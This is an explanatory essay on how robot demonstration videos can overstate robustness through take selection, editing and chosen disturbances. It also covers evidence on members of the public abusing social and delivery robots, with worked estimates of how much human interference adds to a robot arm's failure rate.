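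Stronger disturbances during training can also change how a robot grips. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to carry a person from a bed to a wheelchair while random forces of 300 to 500 newtons struck the person's chest. The robot learned to wrap a hand over the shoulder and hold the body closer, although it received no specific reward for a tighter hold. The tighter hold is useful if a patient has a spasm, but a similar habit in a gripper could crush a paper cup or trap the fingers of someone who needs to take it away. Developers can limit the force during training. In *ClutterDexGrasp*, a training stage that encouraged gentler contact cut the average maximum force by almost half and lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points.

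## What videos of people interfering with robots establish

Robot companies also publish videos in which somebody, usually an employee, interferes with a robot and it finishes its job anyway. Viewers rarely learn how many attempts came before the one they see.

### A robot dog at a door

In February 2018, Boston Dynamics released a video of SpotMini, a four-legged robot with a gripper on an arm, opening a door and getting through it despite a man's attempts to stop it. According to NDTV, the man fends off the gripper with a hockey stick, presses on the door to keep it shut, and then yanks a strap on the robot's rear, twisting the robot on the slick floor.

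Crowe (2018), in *Boston Dynamics' SpotMini Robot Fends off Human to Open Door*, reproduces the company's own description of the video. According to that description, a person drove the robot up to the door, pointed its gripper at the handle and gave a "GO" command, both at the start and again 42 seconds into the video. The robot worked without help after each command. The clip therefore shows two separate autonomous stretches, each from a start that a person had arranged.

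Boston Dynamics added that tolerating such disturbances "improves successful operation of the robot". That is a claim about a success rate, which a video of one door can't support. Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot maker iRobot, told the press he would be impressed if someone from outside Boston Dynamics took the robots to a place they chose, turned them on and commanded them to go through a door. He suspected that this was many years away.

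### A robot hand, a cube and a toy giraffe

OpenAI's 2019 video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube came with a paper and measured results. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the policy entirely in simulation and kept widening the range of simulated conditions as it improved. Existing software chose the moves, and the policy only carried them out. In tests, people put a rubber glove on the hand, tied two of its fingers together, and disturbed it with a blanket, a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy had not trained on any of these.

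OpenAI says its video of a robot hand fully solving a Rubik's Cube is unedited and plays in real time. It also reports that the hand succeeds 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from the hardest scrambles, so viewers know the clip shows one of the better attempts.

These rates don't cover disturbance by the giraffe. According to Sophos, the hand could perform most flips and face rotations under every disturbance tested, "though not at peak performance". This describes single steps, and a typical competition scramble takes about 20 moves to undo. Each move can need both a flip and a face rotation, so a solve can take about 40 steps. If one failed step ends the attempt, the hand needs a 96% success rate per step to solve the cube 20% of the time. At 90% per step, it would solve the cube 1.5% of the time. A hand that performs most steps while somebody disturbs it might therefore still almost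 never solve the cube.

Viewers can also easily miss the equipment. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, three cameras recorded the cube, and in some experiments sensors inside the cube sent the angles of its faces over Bluetooth. The roboticist Ken Goldberg called the result impressive "showmanship" and warned against overstating it. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, likewise tried to distinguish the progress from the publicity.

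Later work has improved on the solving rate. In *FINGR* (2026), a robot hand solved the cube in 10 of 10 attempts and completed 181 of 185 planned turns, so it must have recovered from four failed turns. That record is compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, and it doesn't measure how well the hand resists interference from a person.

### Atlas and the moving box

In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute released a video of the humanoid robot Atlas unpacking and sorting robot parts. According to Toyota (2025), someone interferes by moving the box, partly closing it, and putting items on the floor beside it.

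Boston Dynamics calls its video of the whole task uncut and attributes all the movement to one policy. The task has three parts, such as folding the legs of a Spot robot and putting them on a shelf, and a new text prompt starts each part. The company doesn't say whether a person or a program sends the prompts. If a person does, that person is also deciding when each part is finished, which helps the robot a little.

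Early versions of the policy couldn't cope when a part fell on the floor or the lid of a bin closed. The team demonstrated recoveries from such events and retrained the policy. The film shows the same kinds of events, so it is good evidence that Atlas can use recoveries people have taught it, but weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar interference. The glove and the giraffe were a harder test of that.

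The post includes no success rate or number of attempts. The companies could have measured both, since the Toyota institute's researchers had run 50 blind rollouts per condition in their study of other robots.

### How many takes

A single unedited clip of a robot recovering from a disturbance proves that the recovery is possible. It doesn't show how often the robot recovers, who chose the disturbances, or how many attempts the team filmed to get the clip.

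Suppose a robot survives each disturbance half the time, and a company wants to film it surviving five in a row. The chance in any one take is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If the team films 20 takes, the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰ ≈ 47%

So a robot that fails half its tests has nearly an even chance of giving the company a flawless film. The same calculation for other robots, assuming that every disturbance is independent of the others:

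| Chance of surviving one disturbance | Clean on a single take | At least one clean take in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% | 47% |
| 70% | 17% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

The clip is still some evidence, but its strength depends on the number of takes. The 90% robot was about 19 times as likely as the 50% robot to produce a clean clip if the company filmed once, but only about twice as likely if it kept the best of 20 takes.

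Filming 20 takes also requires little work. A robot that recovers from 50% of disturbances fails at the first one in about half the takes, and it faces only about 39 disturbances across all 20.

Cuts make it even easier to produce an impressive video. If an editor can join recoveries from different takes, a robot that recovers from 50% of disturbances needs ten disturbances on average to produce five successes. Without cuts, it needs 62 on average to recover five times in a row. Knowing that a video is uncut is therefore useful, but much less useful than knowing how many takes were filmed.

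Even a single honest take is not conclusive, because the company also picks the disturbances. A team that knows its robot can handle a shifted box but not a twisted one can choose to shift the box. The person interfering may also know when the robot recovers best, just as the developers in the *RoboChallenge* experiment knew where to put the objects.

### A public stream without an adversary

In May 2026, Figure AI instead streamed its Figure 03 humanoids live as they sorted packages on a conveyor belt. Each robot had to find the barcode, pick up the package and put it down with the barcode facing the belt. heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that the planned eight-hour shift grew to 200 hours, in which the robots sorted 249,560 packages, about one every 2.9 seconds. The robots took turns because a battery lasts about four hours.

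A live stream largely prevents a company from choosing its best take or editing out failures. Figure could have rehearsed in private, and it extended the stream only because the first day went well, but it couldn't hide a breakdown during the stream.

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there had been no failures. A report by heise describes this as 200 hours without a hardware problem, but also mentions dropped and misplaced packages. The total of 249,560 packages therefore includes some that the robots handled incorrectly. An error rate of 1% would mean about 2,500 mistakes. Outsiders could estimate the rate from a recording by checking 1,000 packages at random points, which would take about 48 minutes of footage. If 20 were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 3%.

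Critics disputed both how the robots worked and what the task showed. Some viewers suspected that people were steering the robots remotely, because one robot touched its head as if adjusting a virtual-reality headset. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* found this unconvincing and added that Figure had no reason to lie. The gesture is poor evidence, but a company that sells robots has a reason to make them look autonomous. Figure denied any remote steering, according to Fox News, and said that a robot that gets stuck resets itself. Viewers could have judged the robots' autonomy better from a count of those resets than from the denial.

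The roboticist Ayanna Howard pointed to barcodes facing the wrong way and a package that a robot knocked off the belt, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. She also noted that the robots did only one small part of a logistics centre's sorting work.

The stream is evidence that Figure's robots can work for long periods, but it is hardly any evidence that they can withstand interference. techAU's *Figure's fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* describes a closed loop inside Figure's own building, where the belt carried the same parcels back to the chute. The closest thing to a disturbance came when an employee, who wasn't trying to make the robot fail, stepped within its reach while it was working to stick a name tag on it. techAU saw this as a sign of Figure's confidence in its safety systems, but one approach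 without injury is little evidence about the risk.

Outsiders have had some influence on what Figure shows. The stream began with a challenge from the roboticist Scott Walter. Müller's *Figure AI* reports that Elon Musk later called most humanoid demonstrations staged, using a task with an apple as an example, and that Adcock responded by showing a Figure robot in that scenario. When an outsider sets the task, the company still decides when to film and which attempt to publish, so this falls short of what Brooks asked for.

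### The case for the videos

Defenders of these videos can reply that when many people doubt a robot can do something at all, one real success shows that it can, even if it took 50 takes. Crowe recalls, for example, that humanoid robots had failed at doors during the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency.

TechTalks' *Why the boring new video of Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2025) argues that the sorting film matters more than the company's earlier clips of parkour and dance. Atlas performed those routines from a program, but in the film it sorts parts with a learned policy. Interference strengthens this argument, because a robot replaying fixed movements would reach for where the box was before someone moved it. However, recovering from interference doesn't by itself prove that a robot learned its behaviour, since the humanoid Alex also recovers, using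 checks that an operator programmed.

A video can also show how a robot recovers, which a success rate leaves out. An engineer watching the clip can see whether the robot reaches back for the lid or hits the box until the lid moves.

### What a company should disclose

Most of the missing information would fit in the caption:

| Disclosure | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Takes | Without the number, viewers can't tell a reliable robot from a lucky one | OpenAI gave its success rate alongside the film |
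| Cuts | An editor can join recoveries from separate attempts | Boston Dynamics calls the Atlas video uncut |
| Speed | Faster playback hides hesitation, and a slowed robot has more time to react | OpenAI's full solve plays in real time |
| Teleoperation | A person may steer, restart or prompt the robot | Boston Dynamics gave the times of both "GO" commands at the door |
| Training on the same disturbance | Repeating a practised recovery is easier than meeting a new problem | The Atlas team demonstrated recoveries from fallen parts and closed lids |
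| The tester's instructions | A tester who wants a good film interferes differently from one who wants a failure | A caption could read "told to make the robot drop the part, without touching the robot" |

Viewers need to know how fast the robot carried out its policy as well as the video's playback speed. Atlas usually executes 24 actions from each prediction, which takes 0.8 seconds at demonstration speed. The company reports running policies 1.5 to 2 times faster without much loss of performance. At double speed, the same 24 actions take 0.4 seconds, so the robot looks at the box again sooner.

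The disclosure should also include failures. *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (2026) tests a four-legged robot that flips and turns a large cube while people disturb it. If the cube moves before the robot commits to pressing on it, the robot reaches for it again. A later disturbance can leave the flip incomplete or make the robot fall. A film that showed only the early disturbances would be accurate but would give a much better impression of the robot than the paper does.

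Companies have little reason to disclose how many takes they filmed and how many succeeded. A caption reading "Clean in 3 of 20 takes" looks worse than a rival's flawless clip with no caption, even if the rival needed 60 takes. Customers can change this incentive by asking for the counts before they buy or by bringing their own tester.

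## Interference by members of the public

A company that films its own robot chooses who interferes with it and how, so the unscripted behaviour of passers-by is a useful check on the disturbances testers imagine. Most of the evidence on public interference concerns robots that don't handle objects, such as social robots in shopping malls and wheeled delivery robots on city pavements.

### Children and robots in public places

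*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Children repeatedly blocked its path and insulted it, and some kicked or punched it. The team combined a statistical model of when such abuse happens with a simulation of how people walk around the mall. The robot used this to estimate its risk of abuse and move towards places with more adults before any abuse started. Children then abused it less often.

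Some of the same researchers and others interviewed children who had seriously abused a robot in a mall, including by touching or hitting it. In 13 days of observation, they obtained usable interviews with 23 children aged 5 to 9. Most had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed abusing it. About half abused it even though they believed it could perceive what they were doing. If curiosity is the main motive, a robot arm that hesitates or jerks when somebody touches it may encourage more touching.

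Children also encourage each other to abuse robots. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, studied nine children who had seriously abused a robot, described four stages (approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse), and then checked the pattern on larger samples. In 12 hours of data with 522 children, a child was more likely to approach the robot when other children were there, and more likely to start each kind of abuse when another child was already doing it. In 40 hours of data, 363 children physically abused the robot, about nine an hour. Their abuse became more serious when another child joined in or somebody encouraged them.

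These are correlations, and children who arrive together may already be alike. The rate of nine an hour may also be higher than in a typical mall, since researchers had reason to study places where abuse was common. But the pattern differs from most tests in this field, in which one person disturbs the robot once per rollout. A group of children might hold the cup, cover a camera and push the arm at the same time, then do it again. A policy that recovers from 90% of single disturbances would recover from ten in a row only about 35% of the time, if they were independent.

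Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010), in *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, observed how people behaved around robots at a public demonstration in South Korea. Young people were extremely curious and quite often aggressive. The team called the aggression "bullying", which they defined as improper and violent behaviour meant to cause damage or impede the robot. They described the results as preliminary. Aggression may be less common around robots that people see every day, because a demonstration attracts people who want to see what a robot does.

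*What Drives You to Interact?* (2025), a study of a talking robot in a shopping mall, sorted users by motive, and its categories included "Experiment" and curiosity. Some people will therefore test a robot even if they have nothing against it.

### Delivery robots in American cities

Delivery robots are low, wheeled boxes that carry meals along pavements in a locked compartment. Avride launched its robots in Philadelphia in March 2026 through Uber Eats. Later that month, somebody kicked one several times until it fell over, and the people responsible then put it back on its wheels, Fox News reports. Somebody else sat on a robot. Residents also blocked the robots and sprayed them with paint, according to the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz.

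Other cities had more violent cases. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd in Los Angeles that surrounded and pounded a robot, and a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it on the pavement. The video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", had nearly 2.5 million views.

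Evidence of theft is weaker. Jacobs writes in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate* that some online clips look like attempted thefts. Avride locks the robot's compartment so that only the customer can open it, using an app. An attempt to break in or take the robot alerts a remote operator.

Avride told Fox News that when its robots enter a new area, people often "test" them, for example by stepping in front of them. It said the robot usually stops and waits, and people usually lose interest within about a minute. Avride described the vandalism in Philadelphia as "few cases" and said the incidents had not changed its plans to expand. The company has an interest in playing down the problem, but its account of people being curious about new robots fits the studies of children in malls.

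### How often it happens

Nobody has published a complete count of attacks on delivery robots. A spokesperson for the Philadelphia police told the New York Times, whose article the Business Times reprinted, that the police know nothing about an attack unless somebody reports it, and the chief executive of Serve Robotics, another operator, said that his company very rarely calls them. The available figures come from different sources and count different things:

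| Figure | Who supplied it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 acts of vandalism in 80,000 Kiwibot deliveries at Berkeley | Unclear | No definition of vandalism |
| Incidents in under 1% of 100,000 trips | Serve Robotics | No definition of an incident |
| 99.8% of scheduled deliveries finished | Serve Robotics | Covers every cause of failure, and leaves out attacks that did not stop a delivery |
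| About 5,000 delivery robots in the US, mostly without incident | A financial analyst | No count behind "mostly" |
| 363 children who physically abused a robot in 40 hours | Researchers | One type of robot, and only children |

Lautier reports the Kiwibot figure in *Les robots de livraison se font tabasser en pleine rue*, an article in French, without explaining who did the counting. It works out at 2% of deliveries if each act affected a different delivery, and less if some deliveries were affected more than once. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, gave the "under 1%" figure to the news outlet Semafor, according to Aktuálně.cz. The difference between the two figures doesn't show that people have become kinder to robots, because the companies worked in different places and may have counted different things.

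If about 1% of Serve's trips had an incident and only 0.2% of deliveries failed for any reason, at least four in five deliveries with an incident still reached the customer, assuming both figures cover the same period. A remote operator or a passer-by can help a robot finish a delivery, so a completed delivery is not evidence that the robot recovered by itself.

### Why people say they would kick a robot

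Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist who did her doctoral research at Temple University, ran experiments on what would make people kick a delivery robot. She compared two motives, according to the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn (2026). In *moral violence*, the attacker thinks the robot deserves the kick because it is malfunctioning or in the way. In *instrumental violence*, the attacker kicks the robot for some other gain, in this case $100.

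The chance to gain something mattered more than the wish to punish the robot, according to Aktuálně.cz. Ouellette also asked college students what it would take for them to kick a delivery robot, and one in five said they would consider aggression for $100, the Business Times reports. Saying they would consider it is weak evidence that they would do it, and students are not typical of everyone on a pavement. Few people are paid to kick robots outside the experiment, but attention on social media may be a similar reward.

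Making robots look friendlier may not protect them. Uber Eats' robots have eyes with different expressions, but Ouellette found that humanlike features alone did not make people more willing to spare a robot, according to Aktuálně.cz. In an earlier experiment, reported in *From Fiction to Friction* (Ouellette, 2025), people were more aggressive towards robots that had been presented in a dehumanising way. These findings seem to conflict, but they could both be true if hostile descriptions remove sympathy for a robot and adding eyes does not increase it.

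These motives affect how well a paid tester represents the public. Testers who earn a bonus for each failure have an instrumental motive, so they will look for whatever causes one. A curious child repeats whatever produces an interesting reaction, and a pedestrian annoyed at a robot in the way may kick it once and leave. To imitate these people, a team could give testers different roles, such as "find out what it does" or "get past it quickly", instead of always asking them to make the robot fail.

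### What an arm would face

The table shows how the public's behaviour might apply to an arm fixed to a table or counter and to an arm on a mobile base. The sources don't give a rate for each behaviour, so the third column describes how often the reports mention it. The last two columns are judgements because the delivery robots had no arms.

| Behaviour | Likely motive | Frequency in the record | Fixed arm | Mobile arm |
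|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking or stepping in front | Curiosity, play | Common around new robots, according to Avride, and repeated in the mall | Yes, with a hand or an object in the arm's path | Yes |
| Kicking or punching | Enjoyment, attention, anger | Many reports; about nine children an hour physically abused the mall robot | Yes, if people can reach it | Yes |
| Tipping over | Attention, protest | Several US cities | Unlikely if it is bolted down | Yes, possibly while it holds something |
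| Sitting on it | Fun | A few reports | Unlikely, though somebody may lean on the arm | Yes, on a low base |
| Taking what it carries | Gain | Apparent attempts only | Yes, and easier than with a locked box | Yes |
| Spraying or marking | Protest, attention | Several reports | Yes, and paint could cover a camera | Yes |
| Insults or commands | Enjoyment, curiosity | Common enough in the mall for researchers to report it | Only matters if the robot takes spoken instructions | Same |
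| Ignoring a stuck robot | Indifference or dislike | No count | Yes, for instance when it drops a part out of reach | Yes |

Ouellette counts refusing to help a stuck robot as a category of abuse, along with hacking and filming for social media, according to Temple University (2026). Testers can easily overlook this category because they reset the scene after every rollout. A team could instead leave the robot alone after a disturbance, with the cup on its side or out of reach, and record whether the robot recovers, waits safely or keeps trying something that can't work.

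The record contains less evidence of the disturbances that researchers often use. Nobody in these reports slid an object fifteen centimetres away just before a robot grasped it, but these robots weren't grasping anything, so this doesn't show that the public wouldn't do it to an arm. A person who steps in front of a delivery robot to see whether it stops might well move a cup to see whether an arm follows it.

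### When stopping is the wrong response

A delivery robot can usually stop safely because it is carrying a closed box on wheels. But in *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) warn that if a robot stops suddenly in a dense crowd, the people behind may collide with it. They argue that in some crowds, pushing gently against a person might be less dangerous than stopping. They also point out that a robot that always avoids contact may be unable to move at all.

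Stopping is not always the safe response when someone interferes with a robot arm. If somebody blocks an arm that is pouring hot water, stopping it with the kettle tilted lets the water keep flowing. An arm that stops while holding a heavy pan leaves the pan above anyone underneath. Stopping can also keep a person's hand trapped, as an emergency stop can. The safe response depends on what the arm is doing, so a team should test interruptions at several stages, including lifting, carrying, pouring and letting go.

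While a robot arm waits for a person to leave, the person may also change the task by moving objects. A child who plays with the objects on a table for a minute may leave the cup upside down or take it away, whereas a pedestrian who blocks a delivery robot for a minute doesn't move the restaurant or the customer.

The mall robot's escape strategy would only partly work for robot arms. A mobile arm could drive towards adults, but it would first have to put down or secure whatever it was holding. A fixed arm could at most fold away from the person and wait. A counter may keep strangers away from an arm, while a child at home can reach one every day. Rates of interference measured on pavements are therefore weak evidence about robots in homes, and even weaker evidence about robots in factories, where the people nearby are trained adults.

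### From failures under attack to failures in use

An adversarial test measures how often a policy fails when somebody interferes. To estimate how often it would fail in ordinary use, a team also needs to know how often people interfere. If the policy fails in a share f₀ of undisturbed rollouts and f₁ of disturbed ones, and people disturb a share a of all rollouts, then

failure rate in use = f₀ + a × (f₁ − f₀)

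In the invented cup test, the policy failed 2 of 20 nominal rollouts and 12 of 20 when the tester slid the cup, so f₀ is 10% and f₁ is 60%. If people interfered as often as the Kiwibot figure suggests, a would be 2%:

10% + 0.02 × (60% − 10%) = 11%

The tester's 60% is accurate for cups that somebody slides, but interference adds only one percentage point to the failure rate in this example. With Serve's figure of under 1%, it would add less than half a percentage point.

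The estimated share of disturbed rollouts depends on the unit of the interference rate. Kiwibot's 2% is per delivery, and a delivery lasts much longer than one attempt to shelve a cup. If a delivery takes half an hour and a rollout 90 seconds, the same amount of interference per minute would disturb about 0.1% of rollouts. The estimate from the mall is far higher. An arm working without pause at that speed completes 40 rollouts an hour, so nine children an hour would disturb about 23% of them if each child spoiled one.

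| Assumption about interference | Rollouts disturbed | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of rollouts (Kiwibot's rate, taken per rollout) | 2% | 11% |
| 2% of half-hour deliveries, spread evenly over time | 0.1% | 10.05% |
| Nine children an hour, each spoiling one rollout | 23% | 21% |

The same policy could therefore be barely affected by interference on a pavement but fail twice as often as usual in a mall. All three results assume that the public's interference does as much harm as the tester's slide. That might be far from true, since a gentle touch may do nothing and a kick may end the rollout every time.

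A team can estimate how much each kind of interference adds to the failure rate in use by multiplying how often it happens by how much it raises the chance of failure, then add up the results. Suppose people block the arm in 2% of rollouts, which raises the failure rate in those rollouts by 10 percentage points, and twist the cup out of the gripper in 0.05%, which raises it by 85 points. Blocking then adds 0.2 points to the overall failure rate, and twisting adds about 0.04. Twisting would look much worse in a test report, but fixing the response to blocking would prevent about five times as many failures.

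This ranking treats all failures as equally bad, but if twisting the cup also makes the arm swing at the person, the team should probably fix that first. Rare events also add up across many robots. If 5,000 arms, about the number of delivery robots in the US, each made 100 attempts a day, people would twist the cup away 250 times a day.

The rate of interference can also change over time. Avride says people test robots most when the robots are new to an area, so a rate from the first month of a pilot would probably be too high for later months. People may kick a robot more if it often gets stuck and annoys them, in which case fixing its ordinary failures would also reduce attacks. A widely shared video could raise the rate in every city at once.

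During a pilot, a company could measure how often the public interferes with its robot by having people watch randomly chosen hours of recordings and count every touch, blocked movement and moved object. Incident reports alone would miss most harmless contacts, because people rarely report events like a child poking the robot's arm and walking away.
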